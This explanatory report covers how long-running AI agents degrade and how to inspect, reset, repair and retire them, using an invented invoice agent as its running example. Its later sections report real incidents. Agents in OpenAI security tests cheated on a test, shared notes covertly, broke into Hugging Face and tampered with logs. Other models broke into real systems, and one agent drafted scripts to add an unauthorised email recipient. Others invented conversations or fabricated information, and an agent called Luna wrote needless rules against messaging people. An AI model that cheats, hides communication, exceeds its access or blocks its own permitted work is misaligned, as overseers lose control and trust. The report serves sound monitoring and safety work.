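| Duplicate bill recorded as a separate charge | 5 of 8 |
| Advice that fast payment earns good feedback | 0 of 8 |

The overall detection rate is 70%, but the inspection missed all eight faults of one kind. A tester might learn from such a result that the probes cannot detect 20% of faults. Eight faults are too few to be certain, since an inspection that finds up to 31% of faults of that kind would still miss all eight at least 5% of the time. But the result is a good reason to write new probes for that kind of fault or to rely on another method for it.

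The overall detection rate is also uncertain. Finding 28 of 40 faults gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. If the true rate is 55%, three independent inspections miss 9% of faults instead of 2.7%, so a cautious company would plan with 55%. NASA guidance refers to a standard method for demonstrating a higher detection rate, which requires 29 flawed specimens. If inspectors find all 29 flaws, engineers can claim at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as for 29 clean runs.

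Inspecting the unchanged copies gives the false alarm rate. If inspectors wrongly report faults in two of the 40, and the company inspects every 20 sessions, it can expect six or seven false alarms a year. Making the inspection more sensitive will usually raise that number. The US military handbook for crack inspections covers this trade-off, according to Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*.

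A measured detection rate applies only to the conditions of the test. The FAA does not accept a published figure if the inspectors, equipment or lighting in service will be worse than in the original study. Agent testers should repeat the measurement after changing the probes or the model that grades them. Reviewers should also work under normal time pressure during the test, because a specialist with spare time will probably find more than an accounts clerk who is busy at the end of the month.

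Once the agent is in service, comparing the faults found by two methods can give a rough idea of how many remain undetected. Say probes find 20 real faults, a review of the notes finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The review found half of the faults the probes found, which suggests that it finds about half of all faults and that the total is about 30. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undetected. If both methods tend to miss the same faults, the true number is higher.

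### Detecting slow change between inspections

Ordinary work also produces useful signals, such as payments the accounts staff correct, approval requests the manager calls unnecessary, and the length of the agent's notes. A control chart tracks such a signal and raises an alarm when it differs too much from its usual level. NAVAIR recommends setting the chart's limits from the average and standard deviation of past performance, then investigating whatever exceeds them.

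Suppose the invoice agent makes 40 payments a day and staff normally correct 5% of them, or two a day. A simple chart might raise an alarm on any day with seven or more corrections, which is more than three standard deviations above the average. If the true rate doubles to 10%, the alarm takes ten days on average to go off, because days with seven or more corrections are still uncommon.

A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, reacts sooner to a small lasting change because it adds up the daily excesses. If x is today's number of corrections, the new total is

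S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − 3)

A running total changes each day by the number of corrections minus 3, a value between the normal two corrections a day and the four expected if the rate doubled. The total falls on days with fewer than three corrections, but never below zero. An alarm sounds when it reaches 5.

| Day | Corrections | CUSUM total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
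| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 (alarm) |

No single day came near seven corrections, but the CUSUM chart raised an alarm on day 6. With these settings, it detects a doubling of the rate after about five days on average, half as long as the simple chart takes. If the rate stays at 5%, it gives a false alarm about once in 240 working days, compared with about once in 295 for the simple chart.

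These figures assume that each payment has the same independent chance of needing correction. One muddled note can cause several corrections in a row, so the company should check the settings against test runs in which the agent stayed healthy. Staff must also keep correcting payments with the same care. If they become less attentive, the chart may show an improvement while the agent gets worse.

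An alarm shows that something has changed, but not that the agent has degraded. The bills may have become harder, or a supplier may have introduced a confusing new form. To find out whether the agent has degraded, the tester can give the recent bills to copies of it, some with the old notes and others with the current ones. Individual payments still need their own checks, because a CUSUM chart is designed to detect lasting changes and could miss one very expensive mistake.

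### Events that call for an extra inspection

An interval based on earlier tests may no longer be right if the agent or its work changes. The following events would justify inspecting the invoice agent before the next planned date.

| Event | Why it matters | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model or harness version | The agent may read its old notes differently or keep fewer facts in new ones | The same probes with the old and new versions, both using the live memory |
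| Memory migration | Entries may lose their dates, sources or links to other entries | A sample of notes before and after the move |
| Large edit to the notes | The agent may have deleted an approval or an exception | The edit itself, before the next session |
| New tool or wider permissions | An old fault may now be able to do more harm | Probes that use the new access |
| New kind of work | The probes and measured windows may not cover it | Sessions that involve the new work |
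| Suspicious message or security breach | Someone may have planted false information | Everything the agent has saved since then |
| Serious fault in another copy | Copies with the same model and harness may share it | A search for the same fault in every copy |

The last row follows aircraft practice. The FAA warns that when one aircraft has a fatigue crack, similar cracks usually turn up later in others of the same design, and that a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety because many cracks go unreported. If the agent in the company's Leeds office has misread a shortened approval, the company should also search the notes of its agent in Bristol, even if nobody there has complained.

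Repeated findings should also change the schedule. If an inspection catches 70% of faults and turns up seven, it has probably missed about three. When inspectors keep finding cracks in a fleet, the FAA may require shorter intervals or replacement of the part, because the number of undetected cracks is probably rising too. Likewise, if each inspection of the agent turns up new bad approvals, the company should inspect more often or replace the faulty component. It should also find out why earlier inspections missed any fault that was already there.

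After the model changes, the company has to remeasure the detection window and the probability of detection, which can take weeks. Until then, it can inspect more often and lower the amount the agent may pay without a person's approval. The FAA uses similar short-term measures, such as operating limits and frequent inspections, while engineers work on a lasting fix.

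## Resetting, repairing or retiring a degraded agent

A company can return an agent to nearly the condition it was in a month ago by restoring a copy of its notes and files from then. It can also erase everything and start again. Engineers who find a fatigue crack in metal can repair or replace the part, but they can't return the metal to an earlier condition. Resetting makes some agent repairs easy, but it also erases what the agent has learned, and it can't reverse payments the agent has already made.

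### What each repair removes and leaves

| Repair | Removes | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New context window | Repeated mistakes and outdated messages from this session | Notes, files and model |
| Earlier copy of the notes | Everything written since that copy, good or bad | Faults already in the copy, and errors in files |
| Edited notes | The entries a reviewer corrects | Faults the reviewer did not find |
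| Rebuilt files | Errors in the spreadsheet or database | Notes that describe the old contents |
| New model | The old model's ways of reading and writing notes | All the notes and files, which the new model may handle differently |

The last repair can do damage of its own, as when a model swap in AgingBench led to the loss of stored facts.

None of these repairs reverses what the agent has already done in the outside world. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents to use phones, notes that resetting the phone does not delete social media posts. If the invoice agent has paid Hartley £7,200, the company has to ask for the money back.

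Restoring old notes can even create a new fault. An agent restored to its week 6 notes has no record of the bills it paid in weeks 7 to 12 and may pay them again. The company should restore the notes, the spreadsheet and the supplier database to the same date, then update all three from the bank's records. Repairing only one is risky because models in the planning-grid experiment did worse when their history looked clean but the grid still held the wrong value.

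### Starting a new context

Starting a new context window is the mildest reset. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that ran unattended for tens of hours. Compaction kept it within its context window, but after a few hours it became less active and often fell into idle loops. Starting a new session every hour helped. Five minutes before each reset, the harness prompted the agent to update its memory files, which the next session could read. The weakness of this method is that the agent may already be confused when it writes those notes.

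How much an agent loses when it starts with a new context depends on where it has stored its progress. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), coding agents without their earlier conversation could still build on work saved in the repository. The code did not show which alternatives they had rejected or what they had planned to do next, so a summary had to supply that. The invoice agent's spreadsheet likewise shows which bills the agent has paid, but not that the manager asked it at 11 a.m. to hold everything from Hartley.

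An agent can also lose track of its task. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent whose context was reset during a task. The agent then took up an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. Zava recommends that the harness reload the task and its permissions before letting the agent use tools again, and that developers force a reset during testing to see what the agent does next.

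### When a reset helps and when it hurts

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reset of an agent's working data. In each task, agents answered an average of 33 successive requests about a data set, in a code environment that kept tables and variables between requests. Some requests changed a definition, and others went back to an earlier one. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a task. Many late answers were wrong only because the agent started from a wrong earlier result, which it then processed correctly. Agents also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which may have left them fewer chances to catch such errors.

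The researchers ran the reset experiment with GPT-5.4 on 63 of the 68 tasks, leaving out five on which it had got at most one answer right. They cleared the code environment once, at turn 2, 4, 6 or 15. Their rule for choosing the turn always gives turn 15 in a task of average length. They kept the conversation, so the agent could rebuild its tables from what the user had said. They compared accuracy after the reset with accuracy on the same turns in a run without a reset.

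| Accuracy on those turns without a reset | Effect of the reset |
| --- | --- |
| Low (0–30%) | Slight improvement |
| Medium (30–70%) | Slight improvement |
| High (70–100%) | Substantial loss |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset clears errors when the accumulated state is poor and destroys useful work when the state is good. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because they grouped the tasks by the same scores they used as the baseline for measuring gains. Suppose GPT-5.4's true accuracy on every task were 50%, but by chance it scored 25% in some runs and 75% in others. The tasks with 25% scores would land in the low group and improve to 50% on average in a second run, even without a reset, while the tasks with 75% scores would get worse. The slight gains in the weaker groups could therefore be due to chance. A tester can avoid this problem by running the agent twice without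 a reset, using one run to group the tasks and the other as the baseline for measuring the reset's effect.

The loss in the high group is a reason not to reset a healthy agent as a precaution. The company should first check whether the state is bad, for example by comparing the agent's spreadsheet with the bank's list.

### Why engineers restart healthy servers

Operators of ordinary software restart working systems as a precaution. A program that runs for months may build up unreleased memory or rounding errors until it slows down or crashes. Engineers call this software ageing. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed in *Software rejuvenation* that such a program be stopped and restarted from a clean state, preferably when it is least busy. They applied the method at AT&T, including to a system that collected billing data. The restart leaves the underlying bug in place but clears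 its effects before they cause a crash, and a planned stop usually costs less than an unplanned one.

A long calculation can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues used checkpoints to recover from failures and restarts to prevent them. An agent could use saved memory states and scheduled resets for the same purposes.

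In 2000, Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, worked out when to restart. In their model, a program runs soundly for a while and then becomes prone to failure. From then on, it either fails and needs repair or reaches its planned restart. If the restart comes t hours after the program becomes prone to failure, the average cost per hour is

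cost(t) = [c(failure) × F(t) + c(restart) × (1 − F(t))] / average length of a full cycle

where F(t) is the chance that the program fails before the restart. A later restart spreads the cost over more hours of work but makes an expensive failure more likely.

In one of their examples, taking hours as the unit, the program runs soundly for 240 hours and would then fail after another 2,160 on average, with the time to failure following a Weibull distribution of shape k = 2. A failure costs 3,000 and a restart 150. Restarting 369 hours after the program becomes prone to failure gives the lowest cost, 0.35 per hour. Their formula gives 0.62 per hour for restarting as soon as the program becomes prone to failure and 1.25 for waiting until it fails.

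An intermediate restart time like this is best only if the failure rate rises. Dohi and colleagues prove that if the rate is constant or falling, the operator should restart either as soon as the program becomes prone to failure or only after it fails. In the model from *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation*, the failure rate settles at a constant level if the program releases its resources properly, and increases as leaks accumulate.

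### Applying the calculation to the invoice agent

The comparison of costs and the need for a rising hazard also apply to agents. The table uses the three invented agents from the survival example, where half the copies of each agent fail within 350 sessions. It leaves out the initial sound period and assumes that an unapproved payment costs £5,000, including the reset afterwards, and that a planned reset costs £200.

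| Planned reset after | Falling hazard (k = 0.5), £ per session | Constant hazard (k = 1), £ per session | Rising hazard (k = 2), £ per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 sessions | 31.1 | 13.7 | 5.4 |
| 85 sessions | 23.4 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| 200 sessions | 15.2 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| 350 sessions | 11.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Only after a failure | 3.4 | 9.9 | 13.4 |

Resetting every 85 sessions or so cuts the cost of the agent with a rising hazard by almost two thirds, but it makes the agent with a falling hazard about seven times as expensive. A company that doesn't know how its agent's hazard changes therefore can't use this calculation to choose a schedule.

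Dohi and colleagues also show how to estimate the best restart time directly from observed failures, without assuming a Weibull curve. In their simulation, the estimate settled after about 50 failures. If the invoice agent has a rising hazard, observing 50 failures would take about 18,600 sessions and cost about $11,000 at the earlier price with caching.

Two of their assumptions fit agents badly. The first is that a restarted program is as good as new. An agent with empty notes has to learn again which suppliers send duplicates, so the £200 has to include the cost of slower and worse work after each reset. A reset that keeps the notes avoids most of this cost but may not lower the hazard at all. The second assumption is that the operator can see when the program becomes prone to failure, but the operator gets no signal when an agent writes a bad note.

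### Training models to work without resets

Resets might matter less if models learned during training to handle accumulated state. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a 2026 paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. They turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, memory, files and earlier actions carried over. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train models on whole sequences instead of separate tasks. The trained agents became more reliable in continuous sessions, even on kinds of task they had not trained on. Voss gives no figures for the size of either effect.

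*CRONOS* (2026) tested robots on four tasks in a row with no reset in between. Models trained with and without regular resets did about equally well on the first task. On the second, one model succeeded 40% of the time when trained without regular resets and 26% when trained with them. On the fourth, training without regular resets nearly doubled its success rate. The robots' problem was a disordered physical scene, which may have little in common with an agent's misleading notes.

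Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models with a process closer to the invoice agent's work, in which the model alternates between solving a task and updating what it keeps in its context about its environment. Most companies cannot train a model, but they can put one trained this way through the same long test as other models.

### A repair rule for the invoice agent

Suppose an inspection finds that the invoice agent pays the £7,200 Hartley bill without asking. The company could proceed as follows:

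1. Withdraw the agent's permission to pay, and save a complete copy of its notes, files and settings.
2. Give the same bill 20 times each to copies with the current notes and copies with empty notes. If both pay equally often, the notes are not the cause, and restoring older ones won't help.
3. If the notes are the cause, neutralise the suspect entries one at a time. If correcting one entry restores the right behaviour, edit that entry and every copy of it, and keep the rest.
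4. If no small edit works, roll back to the latest saved state that passes the probes.
5. If no saved state passes, retire the notes and start again.

To find the last state saved before the fault appeared, the tester can try the middle one first, then the middle of whichever half must contain that point. With 12 weekly saved states, this takes at most four rounds, provided the fault stayed in the notes once it appeared.

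The tester should choose which saved state to restore by how the agent behaves when running from it, not by when the fault seems to have started. A reviewer might blame the shortening in week 7 and restore the notes from week 6. But the original note from week 3 already omitted which job the approval covered, so an agent running from the week 6 copy might pay the bill too. The last sound copy could be from week 2, and restoring it would discard ten weeks of notes. It is much better here to replace the entry with the manager's own words and the number of the bill they cover.

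If a rollback is necessary, a person should add back important facts that arrived after the restore point, such as new bank details and suppliers on hold, from the original emails. Copying them from the discarded notes could bring the fault back. The company also has to fix the cause, because the restored agent can make the same mistake if the harness still lets it shorten approvals.

### Confirming that the repair worked

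An agent may stop making a mistake only because it has stopped doing its job. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a system called Wink that corrects misbehaving agents while they work. Wink's evaluation counts a recovery only if the misbehaviour does not return within the next 15 steps and the agent makes clear progress. To meet this standard, the invoice agent would have to ask about the £7,200 bill and still pay the £4,800 one.

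If all 20 replays are correct, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 correct replays, by the same calculation as for clean runs. The tester should include bills from other suppliers, because the edit may have fixed only the Hartley case.

The repaired copy should then work through a simulated stream for at least one detection window (60 sessions in the earlier example) and rewrite its notes several times. Tests on the first day would miss a fault that comes back when the agent next shortens its notes. Until the copy has finished this run, the live agent can prepare payments for a person to approve.

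### When to retire the notes

Even flawed notes may be worth keeping. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compares agents under three conditions that a company could copy. In the Reset condition, the agent loses its earlier state. In Frozen, it keeps that state but can't update it, and in Evolving, it keeps and updates it. If the invoice agent does best with frozen notes, the company can keep them and let only a person change them. If it does best with no notes, the notes are making its work worse.

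The company should also retire the notes if the same kind of fault returns after two repairs, or if reviewers can no longer trace important entries to an original message. It should archive the retired notes because they show what went wrong and contain faults that can be planted in later tests.

When a session fails in *Forage V2* (2026), the harness looks for usable work on disk and, if it finds none, gives a new agent a summary of the run. That is suitable after a server fault, but if the old agent's notes were degraded, a summary of them may pass on the degradation. A replacement invoice agent, for example, should get its supplier list and current approvals from the company's records.

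### Stating and extending a life limit

A life limit should come with the conditions under which it holds. For the invoice agent it might read:

*This agent may work for 200 sessions from empty notes, with the model, harness and memory system tested, an inspection every 15 sessions, and bills above £5,000 in no more than one session in 25. In 29 independent runs of 200 sessions, it made no unapproved payment. This supports at least 90% survival with 95% confidence.*

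A company that can't accept a one in ten risk needs more runs.

Some existing limits on how long agents run are based on engineering constraints. *Forage V2* stops its agents after eight rounds because their context windows fill up. This is a sensible reason to stop, but the limit doesn't show how long the agents remain reliable.

Each repair affects the session count differently. New notes start at zero. Notes restored from week 6 start at 300 sessions because they may contain faults that nobody has found. Edited notes keep their full count.

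The limit marks where the test evidence ends, as the limit of validity does for aircraft, so an agent that reaches it has not necessarily worn out. More testing can extend the limit. For example, testers can continue the original 29 runs to 400 sessions. If none of them fails, the same claim holds for 400 sessions.

Because an agent can be copied, a company can also test the notes of the agent it is using. At session 200, the company could make 29 copies of the agent with its notes and run each through a different simulated stream for another 200 sessions. At ten minutes a session, this takes about a day and a half if the copies run in parallel, while the live agent needs four weeks to complete 200 sessions. If no copy fails, the company can claim at least 90% survival over the next 200 sessions for an agent with these notes. This test is a proposal, and it assumes that the simulated bills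 resemble the real ones to come.

A change to the agent can invalidate its session limit, however few sessions it has run. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) kept the model fixed and gradually added tools, skills and helper agents to the harness. Agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved, with a loss of 34.7% in the worst case. The agents carried no experience forward in this test, so the larger harness was enough to cause the loss. If the company gives the invoice agent new tools in week 3, the original test no longer supports its 200-session limit, and the company has to repeat it with the new harness.

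## Comparing test results with agents in service

A life limit based on simulated bills is a prediction about real work, so the company should compare it with what happens to agents in use. Aircraft engineers compare their test results with the oldest aircraft in service, because those usually show fatigue first. If those aircraft crack much earlier than the test specimen did, as the Comets did, the test did not accurately represent conditions in the fleet.

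Engineers can make this comparison because airlines record each aircraft's flights, repairs and faults. An equivalent record for an agent would include the cycles it has completed, the size of its memory, and events such as compactions, resets and model changes. It would also include failures and near misses, such as a wrong payment that someone stopped in time.

No public record seems to combine all of these. One of the most detailed comes from the AI Village, where a charity runs AI agents for months on shared goals. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a public page about one of these agents, lists 2,038 active hours, 10,281 computer sessions and 358,414 actions. The agent had nearly eight times as many sessions as the invoice agent had in its half-year test, though the sessions may not be comparable. The page doesn't list failures, so it can't provide a failure rate.

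Most public accounts describe individual failures. For each one, a tester should ask whether the failure depended on something left over from earlier cycles or could have happened in the first cycle.

### Chatbots in long conversations

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing team reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, its new chatbot could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies when provoked. Microsoft then limited chats to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to the announcement of these limits. In a later post, the Bing team said that internal testing would not typically have found such long sessions.

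Failure rates per turn from before and after the limits could have made a useful comparison. People could still have 50 turns a day, but only by splitting them into ten sessions, so the rate should have dropped if long conversations caused the failures and stayed the same if every turn carried the same small risk. Microsoft published no such rates, and they would have been hard to interpret because people trying to provoke the chatbot may have given up when it kept starting afresh.

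OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone who mentions suicide to a crisis line but, after many more messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI attributes this to conversation length but gives no failure rates. People in serious distress may also be more likely to have long conversations, which would make those conversations harder to handle from the start.

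In 2026 OpenAI tested giving a model summaries of earlier safety-related context. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI added to the context instead of clearing it as Microsoft had. The improvement suggests that some of these failures happened because the model lacked information from earlier messages, not because it had accumulated too much.

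### A real shop

In 2025 an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and kept notes on its work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent lost money, mostly through mistakes it could have made on its first day. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. After an employee questioned the discounts, the agent announced it would end them but started offering them again within days. Resuming them doesn't show that it was getting worse. Anthropic suspects the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree.

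One episode looks more like a failure that built up over time. On 31 March the agent invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer. It recovered after writing a note about an invented meeting in which security staff explained everything as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. Replaying 31 March once with the agent's notes and once without them would have helped show whether its earlier weeks of work contributed.

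The shop did better in a second phase, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But Anthropic had moved the agent to newer models, given it better tools and made it follow set procedures. Employees had also grown tired of trying to trick it, which would reduce failures even if the agent were no harder to trick than before. Anthropic later invited reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to try instead.

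The same phase included a clearer case of build-up within one conversation. Anthropic had added a second agent, based on the same model, to manage the shopkeeper. The two sometimes chatted all night, and their messages drifted from sales targets to "eternal transcendence". This seems to have taken only a single night, so it is evidence about long conversations rather than months of service. Anthropic eventually stopped it with firmer instructions.

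### A false belief in the AI Village

Agents in the AI Village keep their memories when they move on to a new goal. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the harness prompts each agent about every 40 actions to choose what to remember and write it down. When these notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them, and important facts are sometimes lost, as when an agent forgets that it has a Twitter account and never posts again.

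The agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro often clicked in the wrong place and recorded the result as a software fault. According to the AI Village team's review of 2025, these notes led it to expect that the next misclick would be a fault too. By mid-2026, after more than 1,400 hours, it believed an adversary was operating through its computer. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes how the other agents talked it out of this belief in nine minutes. A week later, the correction was still in its memory. The agent had resumed work on its assigned goals but was no better at them, because it still misclicked.

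After the correction removed the agent's belief in an adversary, the agent returned to its goals, so the belief had probably kept it from them. The misclicks continued, so the belief was not their main cause. This evidence is weak because it comes from one agent, with no uncorrected copy for comparison.

The AI Village team asks whether a fresh Gemini agent would have developed the same pattern, but it can't tell from its records because it normally runs only one copy of each model. In AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, two outside observers describe both models' behaviour in terms of personality, which would suggest that the models themselves are the cause. But the agents also influence one another through a shared chat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints made other agents doubt their own computers. Running a second copy alone with an empty memory would be a better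 test.

Another agent became too cautious. In August 2026 the AI Village team reported that an agent called Luna had filled its memory with rules it had written against messaging people, although its goal was to contact other agents. Other agents based on GPT-5.6 models also restricted themselves, so the models may tend to write such rules from the start, and memory may make them last.

Researchers can now study more than a year of the project's transcripts. If they can reconstruct an agent's memory at several dates, and its model is still available, they could give each version the same probes.

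### One firm's failures

The best failure counts from ordinary work come from a two-person calligraphy business that uses about a dozen specialised AI agents. *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) covers about 4,000 conversations over five months. AI models searched the transcripts and found about 1,900 failures that a person or a software check had caught. The necessary rule or fact was missing from the agent's context in only 0.6% to 2.8% of these failures. In about 91%, the agent had the rule but ignored it or did not recognise that it applied.

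This firm's agents load its rules and documents at the start of each session, so most of these failures could have happened in a first session. The result doesn't contradict Chen's compaction experiments, where agents broke rules that had dropped out of the summary. The firm's agents are more like the invoice agent, whose harness reloads the £5,000 rule every time.

The firm did find that old entries in accumulated notes could make an agent so confident that it did not look for newer information. The firm cleared the note files and now has agents fetch current facts when they need them. It made this change in response to particular incidents and did not measure how often the notes caused harm.

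Its search method could also create a false trend, as inconsistent graders can in a long test. When the firm ran the same search instructions weeks apart, their sensitivity differed by 30% to 50%. An operator should therefore search early and late sessions together.

### The 2026 security incidents

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's security tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that were supposed to work separately had been sharing notes through internal software since May. OpenAI rebuilt the software in early July, which also erased the notes, but by 8 July the agents had created a new place to share them.

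Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, so the tendency to cheat did not need a long history. Their later efforts took days and depended on shared notes, which let each agent start from what others had learned. Erasing the notes left the model and its tasks unchanged, so the behaviour returned.

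Most of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes were hard ones. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed. OpenAI also found that unauthorised communication became more common during training. The model's weights were changing during that time, so the increase isn't cumulative degradation in the sense used for the invoice agent.

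A record of near misses is useful only if the people responsible for the agent see it. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how important those messages were. OpenAI later conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

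Axios reports that Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such cases. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a wrong setting had connected them to the internet. Both conditions existed from the first step, so these failures did not require problems to build up over many cycles.

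Investigators rarely test this directly when they study incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) noted that a draft EU code called for root cause analysis, but the EU had not explained how to do it. METR has since proposed that investigators examine how an agent's reasoning changed during an incident, according to The Decoder. Investigators could also put a fresh copy of the agent in the same situation to see whether it does the same thing.

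### What the "Agent Drift" figures can support

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), an often-quoted paper on agents that decline with use, reports that drift reduces task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and triples the need for human intervention. The first signs appear after a median of 73 interactions.

These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, not from deployed agents, and Rath calls the losses "projected". Rath modelled the agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and it isn't clear that the simulations ran any language model. Readers can easily miss that the figures are simulated, because the limitations section refers to data from financial services and 18-month observation periods.

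The paper measures drift with an index that combines 12 signals, such as how consistently agents answer, which tools they use and how often people intervene. It finds that workflows with low scores need more intervention than those with high scores. Part of this result is automatic, because more intervention lowers the score.

Some of the figures also conflict. The index supposedly falls by 0.08 points per 50 interactions over the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400, a total of 0.54 in those two periods alone. But the index is a weighted average of four categories on a scale from 0 to 1, and the fastest-falling category loses only 46% over 500 interactions, so the index can't fall by more than 0.46 in that time.

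The paper is still useful as a list of signals an operator might record, but it can't show how common drift is, when it starts or how well a remedy works. The index also counts any change from the first 20 interactions as a loss of stability, so an invoice agent could get a worse score after improving by learning to spot duplicate bills.

Some other widely circulated claims have even less evidence. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026) describes an imaginary scenario in which an agent forgets a rule on day 9. The advice to enforce strict rules in separate software is sound even without a real example.

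### How field evidence can mislead

Failure counts mean little without the number of agents at risk. Suppose companies report 30 agents that first failed in sessions 1 to 100, and 10 that first failed in sessions 401 to 500. If 1,000 agents started the first period and only 100 were still running without a failure at the start of the later one, the failure rate rose from 3% to 10% even though the count fell.

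Few agents keep the same model long enough to provide evidence about very long runs. The calligraphy firm used three model versions in five months. Operators may also remove the worst agents first. The AI Village retired o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months, so the remaining agents may look more stable than the original group.

Strange failures, such as an agent promising to arrive in a blue blazer, get more attention than ordinary ones, such as an agent selling a drink too cheaply. The AI Village team did make one systematic search, which found 64 cases in 109,000 reasoning summaries where an agent said it would make something up and then did so. Grouping those cases by how long each agent had been running would show whether the rate changed over time.

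Service records may omit both errors that nobody noticed and safeguards that worked. If the invoice agent pays the wrong amount and nobody notices, the company will count the session as a success. The calligraphy firm first reported that its written rules had caught none of 19 cases in which agents repeated settled work. It later added that its method could not have detected a rule that worked, because nothing would have gone wrong.

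### A minimal log for the invoice agent

The company can avoid many of these problems by recording the following from the first session.

| What to record | What it helps to show |
| --- | --- |
| Session number since the notes were last empty, with the type and size of each bill | Whether failures rise with age for similar bills |
| Versions of the model, harness, instructions and tools | Whether an outside change caused a failure |
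| Copies of the notes and files before and after each session | Whether older notes would have led to the same decision |
| Compactions, large edits, resets and restored copies | Whether failures tend to follow certain events |
| Every payment and approval request, with the original approval | Whether the agent broke the rule or became too cautious |
| Failures and near misses, when each began and who caught it | How long the detection window is |
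| Every inspection, including those that found nothing | Whether people have started to look less carefully |
| The reason for any reset or replacement | Whether the worst agents left the record early |

The agent must not be able to change this log, since Greenblatt reports that agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs. Storage is unlikely to be a problem. If the notes and files take up 1 MB, copying them before and after each of 1,300 sessions takes about 2.6 GB.

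The company can use these records to compare its agents with those in the long test. Suppose it predicted from the test that 10% of agents would make an unapproved payment within 200 sessions. If it has 12 agents, it should expect about one to do so. If the prediction is right and the agents fail independently, the chance of five or more failing is less than 1 in 200, so that result would mean the test had probably missed something. But the agents may share a bad instruction or an unusual supplier, so the company should check for a common cause before changing the life limit.

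Near misses provide evidence sooner than actual failures if they happen more often. Suppose an agent makes an unapproved payment in one of every 500 sessions, and in one of every 50 it attempts an unapproved payment that software blocks. Half a year of work, or 1,300 sessions, will produce about three unapproved payments and 26 blocked attempts. The company should analyse the two separately, because they may have different causes.

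After a failure, the tester can also use the saved copies to run the same replays as for the Hartley bill, comparing the notes from just before the failed session with those from week 1.
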